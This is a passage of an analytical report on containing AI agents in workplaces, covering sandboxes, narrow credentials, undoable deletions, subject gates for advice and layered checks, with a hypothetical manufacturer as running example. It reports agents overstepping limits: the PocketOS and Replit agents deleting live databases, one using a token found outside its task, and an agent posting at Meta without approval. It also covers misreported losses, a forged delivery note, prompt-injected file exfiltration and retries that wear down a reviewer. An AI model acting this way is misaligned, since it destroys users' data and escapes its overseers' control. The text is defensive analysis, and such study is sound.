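The founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it was valid for everything in the company's Railway account. The agent then deleted the volume with a single request. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports Crane saying that the deletion took nine seconds and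 also destroyed the backups, which were on the same volume.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found an account-wide token on the user's machine and deleted a live volume, although nobody had asked it to delete a database. The credential mismatch and the token's original purpose rest on Crane's account. The agent's reasons are less certain still. When Crane questioned it, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked, but a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true.

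The two accounts also differ on the backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the data but had done so by 27 April, apparently in full.

Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from its dashboard, but deletions through the API, the interface that other software uses, took effect immediately. This had surprised at least one other customer. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a user asks for the return of a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee explains that the 48 hours apply only to the dashboard. Railway announced on 1 May, in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), that it had extended the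 delay to the API.

A token valid only in the test environment would probably have prevented the loss, because Railway would have refused to delete a live volume with it. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Most of the types he lists also limit only where a token works, not which actions it allows there, so a token for managing the live site's domains might have allowed deletion on the live site too. PocketOS would also have needed to keep that token where the agent couldn't read it.

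The 48-hour delay would not have stopped the request, but it would have let PocketOS undo the deletion. Crane also criticised Railway for not asking for confirmation. Confirmation would have helped only if a person had to give it, since an agent that requests a deletion can also confirm it.

### The Replit deletion

A similar loss had occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building apps. Fortune (2025) reports that during a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Most of the details come from Lemkin's social media posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. It is less clear than at PocketOS what obstacle the agent faced, because the only sign of one is the agent's own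 explanation, which mentions empty query results.

The freeze seems to have been advisory, since no software prevented the agent from making changes. According to SaaStr, Replit apps had used the same database for testing and for live customer data. Separate databases would have prevented the loss, and Replit began introducing them within days. According to its documentation, Replit now automatically connects the agent's sessions to the development database and the published app to the live one. An agent that ignores a freeze should therefore damage only test data.

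The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but in a later post, reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the restoration had worked. After an incident like this, a person should check the backups before believing the agent's account of what was lost.

### The layers of a sandbox

Suppose the manufacturer now builds a sandbox for the invoice agent that stopped the backup.

The sandbox starts by limiting the agent to one working folder, which contains the current invoices but not the old script. Many sandboxes restrict writing more tightly than reading. Zed, a code editor, by default stops its agent from writing outside the project folders or making network requests. Claude Code's sandbox allows writing only in the user's workspace but allows reading more widely. In a sandbox like that, the invoice agent might still find the password. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent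 for office work, can reach only the folders its user has chosen, and one setting lets it change files but not delete them.

Passwords can also be stored in environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to programs. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent with a command line can read secrets in these variables even when a sandbox is on. The manufacturer should remove any passwords from them before the agent starts.

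The limits must also apply to every program the agent starts, or a script inside the sandbox could launch a second program that runs outside it. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains that Cursor chose a Mac sandbox partly because its restrictions cover a command and everything that command launches. The manufacturer can also cap the memory and disk space the agent's scripts use, so that a faulty script doesn't slow down the accounting system.

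Network rules then limit where those programs can connect, usually by blocking every connection except those to a short list of addresses. Podala Narasimha proposes giving an agent that manages servers no direct route to them. The agent could reach only the model and a gateway, and tools behind the gateway would hold the passwords and make the changes. In such a design, the invoice agent could not contact the backup server even with the right password.

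The tools' credentials should last only as long as the task. Podala Narasimha proposes that the gateway exchange the user's credential for a narrower one that permits only what both the user and the agent may do:

permitted actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

For example, the warehouse supervisor is allowed to order parts but not pay for them, so the agent can't make payments when it works for him, although it can when it works for the finance manager. If each credential covers one invoice and expires after 15 minutes, a copy left in a log will be useless the next morning.

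Finally, the manufacturer needs separate test and live systems, with different databases and credentials. If the two systems share a password, an agent working in the test system also has the password to the live one.

Podala Narasimha proposes repeating the most important rules in the system that makes the change. In his design, the software that manages the servers blocks an agent from deleting a running program, even if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. But his sample rule applies only to requests made under an agent's identity. The PocketOS agent used a token for the whole company account, so a rule like this might not have applied to it. If a deletion can't be undone, the rule should apply to everyone, including administrators.

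A company should also check that its sandbox is running. NVIDIA warns that some agent sandboxes turn off silently when the host computer lacks a feature they need. At the start of each session, the manufacturer could run a script that tries to open a forbidden file and stops the agent if the file opens.

### Containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ in how hard they are to escape. An ordinary container isolates a program but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the computer. As Podala Narasimha explains, a single flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. A product called gVisor puts a second kernel, written as ordinary software, between the program and the real one. A virtual machine goes further and behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel.

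The stronger options have practical drawbacks. gVisor slows down programs that make many requests to the operating system. Cursor rejected virtual machines on the Mac because, according to Haugland, they started too slowly and used too much memory. Anthropic used one anyway for Claude Cowork because office workers are less likely than programmers to understand the commands they would have to approve. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the user outside and kept the agent's code inside. Customers' security teams also found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the machine.

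For the manufacturer, the choice between a container and a virtual machine probably matters less than which credentials the agent gets. The PocketOS agent had a valid token and an address that accepted it, and it could have used both from inside a virtual machine. An ordinary container without an administrator's password would protect better against that kind of shortcut. A virtual machine is worth using when the agent runs code from strangers, or when the same computer holds something the agent must never touch.

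### Getting back what an agent destroys

The sandbox eventually has to let real work through. The company can then reduce the harm by checking a change before it takes effect, or by making sure it can reverse the change.

In a trial run, software works out what a command would do and shows the result without carrying it out. Railway's dashboard similarly collects changes and applies them only when the user deploys them. For the manufacturer, a trial run of the payment file could list every supplier and amount. These details may no longer be correct if something changes before the real run, such as a supplier's record, so the software should compare the real payments with the trial and stop if they don't match.

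Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but the delay must be longer than the gap between checks. Suppose the agent deletes the supplier register at 6 p.m. on Friday. With a 48-hour delay, the deletion becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, and the purchasing manager discovers it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 15 hours too late. A 72-hour delay would give her until Monday evening. A shorter delay could work with an immediate alert if someone reads alerts at weekends. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay.

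Delaying deletion can also get in the way of legitimate work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another thread on Railway's forum, a user has deleted a volume on purpose but can't install a replacement because the old one still counts towards a storage limit. According to the reply, users can't force the deletion through early. An authorised person could have a way to override the delay, as long as the agent can't use that person's credentials.

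Backups should be stored in a different place, under different credentials, so that no single command can delete both the data and its copies. A backup restores only the data that existed when it was made. If the nightly backup finishes at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the database at 4 p.m., the manufacturer loses 14 hours of entries unless it can reconstruct them from emails and bank statements. Restoring the database also would not reverse a payment. The accounting system might show the invoice as unpaid again, and the agent could pay it twice.

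Someone also has to stop the agent before the recovery begins. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to fix the mistake. Podala Narasimha recommends a rehearsed shutdown procedure that cancels the agent's credentials, closes its sessions and cuts off its network access. He would also halt an agent automatically after several failed attempts to fix the same problem or several refusals in a row.

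### Permissions for each kind of action

An agent can have a lot of freedom in a test system and much less in the live one. Podala Narasimha sets out permissions for three environments: development, where people build and experiment; staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system; and production, the live system. The examples in the second column apply his scheme to the manufacturer's purchasing agent.

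| Kind of action | Purchasing example | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Look up an order | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose | Draft a payment for a person to release | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Act | Place an order or make a payment | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | Approval first |
| Destroy | Delete a supplier record | Approval first | Approval first | Forbidden |

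The agent can place any number of practice orders in development, provided that no real supplier receives them. In the live system, it can prepare the week's payments but needs approval to send them, and it can't delete supplier records. If it creates a duplicate record, it can propose marking the duplicate as inactive, and an employee can delete it later.

The finance manager could avoid 200 separate approvals a week by approving an exact list of payments, as she did for the overdue invoices. Automatically allowing small orders within the commitment budget would be less strict than the scheme.

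An action with a harmless name can be destructive. Changing a supplier's bank details may permanently erase the old account number, even though it looks like an ordinary edit. Podala Narasimha faces the same problem with servers, where reducing the number of running copies of a program to zero shuts it down, so his rules check the requested number as well as the tool's name. The manufacturer could similarly treat reducing an order to zero as a cancellation, and keep the old value whenever the agent overwrites a field.

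### Fewer interruptions, but how much finished work?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent, and Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones. For an employee who would otherwise deal with 50 interruptions a day, those reductions would leave 8 and 30 respectively. However, the two companies measured different things in different products. Cursor's sandboxed agents may also have been doing easier work, since only about a third of requests on its supported platforms run in the sandbox.

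Neither figure measures how many tasks the agents finished. A badly designed sandbox could reduce both prompts and finished work if the agent gave up. Haugland acknowledges that a naive sandbox would break an agent's work, because even routine commands can need unexpected permissions. In Cursor's tests, agents kept retrying the same blocked command, so the developers changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible and sometimes to suggest asking for more access. Haugland reports that the agents then recovered much better and that their scores on Cursor's own benchmark improved significantly, but gives no numbers.

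This matters for safety as well as convenience, because an agent may try to work around a refusal. If the invoice agent gets the message "access denied", it may look for another way into the database. A better message would be "The backup has locked the database until 2.30 a.m. Try again then, or ask the finance manager." This gives the agent an authorised way to finish the task. The agent can still ignore the message, so the sandbox has to block the unauthorised routes.

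Cursor's and Anthropic's figures come from their own coding tools, and an office may need a different balance. A coding agent can do much of its work on a private copy of the code and submit the result for review. The invoice agent can also draft payments for review, but its job isn't finished until the bank sends the money.

### Harm through permitted routes

Every permission that lets the invoice agent do its job in the live accounting system also lets it do the job wrongly.

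Anthropic concluded from a report about Claude Cowork that allowing an internet address means allowing everything an agent can do there. Someone had placed hidden instructions in a file, and the agent sent other files from the user's folder to an attacker's account. The files went through an address that the sandbox had to allow because the product needs it. The sandbox worked as designed, but it checked only the destination. Anthropic then added a check that accepts only the session's own credential.

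The agent can also take a shortcut without leaving the sandbox. Suppose the accounting system blocks a $4,200 invoice for 100 bearings because the delivery note shows only 80. The agent's jobs include attaching delivery notes that suppliers email. To get the invoice paid, it writes a false note for 100 bearings and attaches it. The quantities match, the system pays, and the company loses $840. The agent used only its normal folder and tools and a valid credential.

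In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call this weakness "self-attestation", meaning that the party under inspection supplies the evidence. In a catalogue of their own agent tasks, they also found 47 checks that pass when the thing they should inspect is missing, all in code that had already passed review. An agent could have satisfied one of them by deleting its work. A rule such as "pay if no delivery note shows a shortage" has the same flaw, because the agent could remove the note.

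They recommend a check that the agent cannot alter. The manufacturer could have the warehouse scanner send delivery notes straight to the accounting system, and let the agent read them but not add or change any. This would stop the false note, but the agent could no longer enter the notes that suppliers send by email, so an employee would have to. If only a few arrive each week, the protection is worth the extra work. If most deliveries come with emailed notes, the company may be tempted to restore the agent's permission to add them.

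It would be unwise to assume that any of these boundaries will hold. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside the companies testing them. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases.

### A test with decoy passwords

If the manufacturer's sandbox works perfectly, the agent can't read the old script, contact the backup server or use yesterday's credentials. It can still do anything its current credential allows. If that credential covers a whole weekly payment run of $150,000, the agent could misdirect up to that amount among approved suppliers before anyone noticed. If it covers only one $4,200 invoice from one supplier, the agent can wrongly pay out at most $4,200 in that session. Narrower credentials therefore reduce the remaining risk more directly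 than a stronger sandbox does, but the harness has to issue a new one for every invoice.

It is still unclear how much less work agents finish under such limits. To find out, researchers could give the same agents several hundred office tasks in a copy of a company's systems. Some tasks would be routine, while others would include an obstacle, such as a locked database, an expired login or a missing document. For some obstacles, the only right response would be to stop and ask. The researchers would also leave decoy passwords in old files and settings. The decoys would open nothing, but the system would record any attempt to use them.

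One group of agents would work without a sandbox. A second would have limits on files and network connections, a third would also have credentials for one task at a time, and a fourth would have all of these plus error messages that explain each refusal. The researchers would count the tasks finished correctly, the interruptions, the attempts to use decoys and the harmful changes made with permitted tools. They would also delete some records and time how long the company's staff took to restore them.

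About 200 tasks per group would usually be enough to detect a drop from 90 to 80 per cent in the share of tasks finished correctly. Detecting rare shortcuts takes a much larger test. Even if an agent took no shortcuts in 3,000 tasks, its true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At 200 invoices a week, that would be about ten shortcuts a year.

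## Can harmful advice be prevented by restricting subjects?

A credential that covers one invoice limits what the pump manufacturer's agent can pay, but not what it can tell people. When it told the warehouse supervisor that he didn't need a respirator for short jobs with solvent, it changed no record and spent no money. If the supervisor believes the answer, he will open the drum and breathe the fumes, and no limit on the agent's own actions can stop him.

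Advice causes harm when someone follows it, and that person may have far more power than the agent. Domain gating can prevent this harm only if software detects questions on the excluded subjects and most of the dangerous answers concern those subjects.

### An engineer at Meta follows an agent's advice

In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, but the agent posted it on the forum without asking for approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, Meta staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

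Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that the employee knew from a disclaimer that the answer came from a bot. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* mentions that Meta's internal report cited further, unspecified issues, so the advice may not have been the only cause.

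An approval prompt could have stopped the agent from posting the answer without authorisation, but the engineer might still have approved the post or passed on the same advice in person. A sandbox around the agent would not have helped, because the employee who followed the advice used their own access. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company and so has a commercial interest in the point, says in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output".

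A subject gate is a poor fit here because engineers use such an agent for technical questions. Meta could have barred advice on a narrower subject, such as changes to live systems, but that may be where engineers most want help. It would probably be better to control what employees do. The system that holds the data could require a second engineer to approve any change that gives more people access, whoever suggested it.

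### New York's chatbot for business owners

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check local rules. When journalists tested it in 2024, it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips. It also told shops they could refuse cash, which a city law forbids. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot also suggested landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

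New York City left its chatbot online, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot*. Officials added a more prominent warning against using its answers as legal or professional advice, but THE CITY (2024) found that the bot was still encouraging illegal behaviour. Officials later improved some answers and appear to have restricted the questions the bot would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving. The city had taken it down by 4 February. According to The Markup, building its foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

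The city warned business owners not to rely on the bot for its intended purpose. The warning would not have returned tips that an employer had kept from workers, and the *Moffatt* ruling against Air Canada suggests that it might not have protected the city either. But a ban on legal subjects would have made the bot useless, since questions about business rules are nearly always legal questions. The bot needed to give correct answers within its subject. The minimum wage, for example, is a published number, so software could have copied it from the official page instead of having a model generate it.

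### From the question to the safety officer

The manufacturer can set up its gate by listing the subjects that need a qualified person to answer, such as chemical safety, employment law and tax, and naming someone for each. It can also give examples of what each subject includes and excludes, because "chemical safety" could otherwise cover every order for solvent.

A classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories, then reads each question before the agent answers. It needs the previous few messages as well, because "Do I need one for this?" means nothing by itself. The result determines what happens next:

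| What the supervisor writes | Who or what answers | What he receives |
|---|---|---|
| How much is a drum of this solvent? | The agent | Price and delivery date |
| What ventilation does it need? | Approved text | The passage from the current safety sheet, word for word |
| Can I skip the respirator for ten minutes? | The safety officer | Her decision, and a note that he should wait for it |
| Some of it splashed in my eye | Approved text, with an alert to the safety officer | First-aid instructions and the emergency number, at once |

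The last row matters because a gate that puts every chemical question in a queue would delay help in an emergency.

The gate should also check the agent's reply. If the supervisor asks whether three more drums can arrive by Friday, the question passes. The agent might answer, "Yes, and you won't need masks if you keep the doors open." A check on the question alone would miss this advice because the supervisor asked only about delivery.

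Finally, the manufacturer should withhold tools for excluded subjects. For example, an agent that may not advise on employment law does not need a tool for editing payroll deductions. Withholding tools limits only what the agent does, so the gate is still needed to control what it says.

### What the gate does to 10,000 questions

Suppose the manufacturer's staff ask 10,000 questions, and 200 of them seek advice that only a qualified person should give. A gate that catches 95 per cent of these stops 190 and lets 10 through. If it also wrongly stops 3 per cent of the other 9,800, that adds 294 harmless questions. A qualified person then receives 484 questions, of which only 190, or 39 per cent, needed their advice.

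This happens because regulated questions are rare. If there were 2,000 of them, the same gate would divert 1,900 correctly and 240 wrongly, so 89 per cent of referrals would be correct. At five minutes each, the original 484 referrals take about 40 hours, including more than 24 hours on harmless questions. This can cause the same fatigue as approval prompts.

Published error rates are hard to apply to such a gate. In the closest test, *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), Chua, Chan and Khoo compared ways of detecting off-topic questions for a Singapore government agency. They had GPT-4o write descriptions of assistants' jobs and questions that did or did not fit those jobs. They measured recall, the share of off-topic questions a method caught, and precision, the share of the questions it stopped that were off-topic.

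A small classifier trained for the task scored 0.99 on both precision and recall. GPT-4o, instructed to refuse off-topic questions, had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97. A cruder method, which scored how similar a question was to the job description, had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.42.

These precision figures assume a test in which about half of the questions are off-topic. In the manufacturer's office, only 2 per cent are regulated. If each method made the same kinds of errors there, the results would be roughly as follows:

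| Method | Regulated questions caught, of 200 | Harmless questions stopped, of 9,800 | Share of referrals that belonged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 198 | 100 | 67% |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 194 | 610 | 24% |
| Similarity score | 84 | 130 | 40% |

A filter advertised as 99 per cent precise could still be wrong about a third of the questions it diverts. A company that buys one should ask what share of harmless questions it stops, because that figure, unlike precision, doesn't depend on how common regulated questions are.

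Real questions would probably be harder to classify. When Chua and colleagues tested the trained classifier on an outside collection of attempts to misuse a model, recall fell to 0.68, although another version reached 0.84. They warn that invented questions may differ from those of real users, and they worked mainly in English. A question can also be dangerous without being off-topic. For example, a question about a respirator for a solvent that a purchasing agent has just ordered could seem relevant to the agent's work.

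Filters seem to do worse when they have to tell risky requests from safe ones within a profession. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested them on risky requests based on the policies of legal bodies. On requests based on an American Bar Association policy, Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 score of 0.58 and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 0.52. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect filter scores 1. A filter that scores near 0.5 might catch half of the risky requests, and half of the requests it flags might be safe. The test didn't measure whether the filters could recognise a legal question, which is probably easier.

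Checks on the reply have weaknesses too. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared automatic checks with doctors' judgements of 100 messages that AI had drafted for patients. The better system, which could look up related material before judging a draft, found 64 per cent of the broad kinds of error the doctors had marked, and about 60 per cent of the errors it reported matched theirs. When it had to name the exact error, those figures fell to 58 and 44 per cent. A check like this would have some value as a second barrier, but it is not reliable enough to decide whether advice about a respirator is safe.

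### Good answers and poor decisions

An Oxford trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 suggests that the manufacturer would be making a mistake if it let its agent answer health questions because the model scores well in medical exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios to deal with as if they were at home. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use.

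Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People who used those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group, most of whom searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge, chose the right course about as often as the people who used the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

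The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, so much of the information was lost before the user made a decision. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Many users also left a correct suggestion out of their final answer, perhaps because the models offered an average of 2.2 conditions and only about a third of these were right.

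In one extreme case, two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A check on the reply can rely only on what the user wrote, so advice to rest may look sensible if he left out how suddenly his headache began. Showing approved text has the same problem. Even if the safety sheet is correct, a supervisor who works in a tank could read the section for well-ventilated rooms. The manufacturer would do better to have the software or the safety officer ask where he will work and for how long before he is shown anything.

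The trial also weakens the objection that gating deprives people of useful help, since the control group did at least as well without the models. But that group could search the internet, whereas a gate that refers someone to an absent colleague may leave them without help. The trial tested models from 2024, so its results may not apply to newer ones.

Evidence about newer systems is disputed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The test presented 60 cases written by clinicians under varied circumstances, producing 960 responses. The tool recommended less urgent care than necessary in 52 per cent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test was very different from how people use a health chatbot, because the tool had to answer with a letter from A to D and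 couldn't ask questions. They tested five other recent models with both exam-style and ordinary messages. Both studies measured models' replies, so neither can show whether people now make better decisions when they use these systems.

### Where laws and policies draw the line

A 2025 Illinois law restricts AI by subject. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and maintain records, but not to make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. The professional must also review and approve any treatment plan the AI produces. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

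Whether a reply counts as therapeutic communication under the act depends on purpose and setting as well as subject. Reassurance and empathy in response to distress count only if they are offered in a clinical or professional setting and intended to address someone's mental health. The act exempts religious counselling, support from people with similar experiences, and public self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. The sentence "That sounds exhausting, have you talked to anyone?" could therefore be lawful from one service and unlawful from another. A filter that checks only the words can't distinguish these cases, so a company has to resolve this when it decides what service to offer.

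Model developers set boundaries by contract. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November prohibits customers from building or offering AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The October 2025 version covered providing such advice in general. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that some lawyers mistook that version for a ban, although OpenAI said that the model's behaviour had not changed and ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request. The new wording applies more clearly to businesses like the manufacturer, which offers an agent to its staff. The policy is only an advisory control until the business builds a way to enforce it.

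Someone then has to define the excluded subject. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that the practice of law often has no better definition than "what lawyers do", and American states define it differently. In 2014, South Carolina's highest court decided that LegalZoom, a website that helps customers fill in legal forms, was not practising law. A company called Nippon is seeking $10.3 million from OpenAI and a permanent injunction to stop it practising law, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*. If Nippon won, OpenAI would have to turn "practising law" into rules that software could apply.

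Whether advice requires a licence is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The employee at Meta followed technical advice that no profession controls, and the supervisor could damage his lungs whether or not the law requires a licence to advise him. Many questions covered by a lawyer's licence are harmless, such as what "net 30" means in a contract. The manufacturer has to follow licensing law, but it should also restrict other subjects according to how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone.

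### What it costs to withhold an answer

In some tests, models seldom refuse medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused none in English but 2 per cent in Zulu, so a company whose staff write in several languages should test its domain gate in all of them.

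Other results are less reassuring. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused questions in five of eight sets, at rates from 8.0 to 99.4 per cent. In two of the sets, it mainly refused basic science, such as anatomy and the way drugs act on cells. A company's agent built on a model like this may refuse such questions even if the company's own gate allows them. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), only two of 20 models refused any of 610 mental health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, concentrated among questions about psychiatric medication and requests that appeared to come from clinicians, who would be among those best able to judge the answers.

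These counts also depend on how "refusal" is defined. *HealMed* counted a reply only if it declined to answer and gave no useful information. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, also includes replies that redirect the conversation. It warns that a badly designed refusal can add to someone's distress or make them less likely to reach proper care. A reply of only "I can't discuss that" may technically be safe, but it gives the supervisor no help with the open drum.

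When an AI agent is barred from a subject, some people will ask elsewhere. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who advises on AI, expects people without lawyers to keep using ChatGPT for legal advice whatever its terms say. Employees whose questions are blocked at work may likewise use their own phones to ask them.

Whether the gate is worth the staff time it takes depends largely on how often the agent would have been wrong. Suppose that without a gate the agent would give harmful answers to 5 per cent of the 200 regulated questions, or 10 answers. The gate lets 10 of those questions through, which would produce an average of 0.5 harmful answers. If the qualified person who handles the referrals always answers correctly, the gate prevents the other 9.5. This works out to one harmful answer prevented for every 51 referrals, which take a little over four hours of that person's time. If the agent were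 wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time, preventing each harmful answer would take more than 42 hours.

It is worth taking four hours to prevent an injury, but not to correct a mistake about which form to file. The manufacturer should therefore gate a few subjects, such as chemical safety, where a wrong answer could do lasting damage. A broad gate on "legal matters" would send the lawyer many routine contract questions and might leave her less time for the important ones.

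### Dust masks in the solvent order

An ordinary request can lead to harmful advice. The supervisor might ask, "Which of these two solvents is cheaper to use, given that Tom has asthma?" The question is about purchasing, but the answer affects Tom's health. The gate could send every mixed question to a person, which would cause more false alarms, or the agent could answer the part about cost and refer the rest. If the agent answers only about cost, the supervisor may assume both solvents are safe for Tom.

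The agent can also be wrong about a permitted subject. Suppose a bearing is out of stock and the agent recommends a substitute that is the same size but can't carry the same load. The factory installs it, and a customer's pump fails. The gate worked as intended, because choosing parts is the agent's job.

An action can also work as advice. The agent might add a box of paper dust masks to the solvent order because other customers often buy them together. The supervisor finds the masks beside the drum and assumes they are the right protection, although they don't stop fumes. The gate had nothing to check because nobody asked a question and the agent wrote no answer. The safety officer could keep a list of the equipment that may accompany each hazardous product, and the ordering system could enforce it, but this would prevent the mistake only for products on the list.

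To find out whether gating reduces harm, researchers would have to measure what people do after they get an answer. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated users predicted how real people would fare, so testing only the agent's replies would not be enough. Researchers could randomly assign office and warehouse staff to work through realistic situations with no gate, with a gate that refers excluded questions to a specialist, or with one that first asks for missing details and then shows approved text. The situations would include mixed questions, bad recommendations about parts, and orders that imply advice. Participants could also use their own phones, as some would at work.

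Specialists who didn't know which system a participant had used would judge the final decision. The trial would need about 430 independent decisions in each group to detect a fall in unsafe decisions from 10 to 5 per cent. The researchers would also record how long people waited and how often they gave up or asked another chatbot. If the gate reduced unsafe decisions about chemicals without sending many people elsewhere, the manufacturer should keep it for that subject. If most harm came from substitute parts and dust masks, the money would be better spent on checking the catalogue.

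## What the five controls do in combination, and what they cost

The dust masks that got past the subject gate would also have got past a spending cap, because a box costs a few dollars, and a sandbox, because it has to let the agent place orders. Companies usually respond to gaps like this by using several controls at once. This helps less when the controls fail in the same cases.

### When two checks miss the same payment

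Suppose a reviewer model and a manager each miss 10 per cent of harmful payments. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1 per cent will get past both. That is correct only if their misses are independent. If they miss exactly the same payments, 10 per cent get through and the second check adds nothing. For two checks with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation *r* between their misses, the share that both miss is

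*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, the share is 5.5 per cent. It can also fall below 1 per cent if the company chooses a second check that catches what the first tends to miss.

Adding more checks helps very little if some cases defeat all of them. The invoice for leaking gaskets was one, because the reason to withhold payment existed only in a phone call. Suppose 2 per cent of harmful payments are like this, and each control misses 10 per cent overall but fails independently in the remaining cases:

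| Number of controls | Missed if all failures are independent | Missed if 2% of cases defeat every control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

The manufacturer would gain more from a field in the accounting system where the purchasing manager records disputes than from a third check of the same documents.

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught 14.6 per cent of the dangerous commands that the reviewer model blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed. This is some evidence that people are more likely to miss the commands that the model misses.

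Two models may share even more blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement could be due to chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that in their own earlier work, where one copy of a model handed tasks to another, both copies failed on 90 per cent of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model reduced this overlap, but changing only the vendor did not. These agents were working together, not checking each other, so the figure doesn't measure how often a reviewer model would miss an agent's mistakes. The overlap is still a good reason to test the reviewer on cases that the agent got wrong.

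A check also becomes weaker if the agent can keep trying. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad requests, and the agent submits ten versions of a bad request. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. Limiting the agent to three attempts reduces this to about 14 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because each refusal may help the agent find a version that the reviewer will accept.

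### Which layer caught which error

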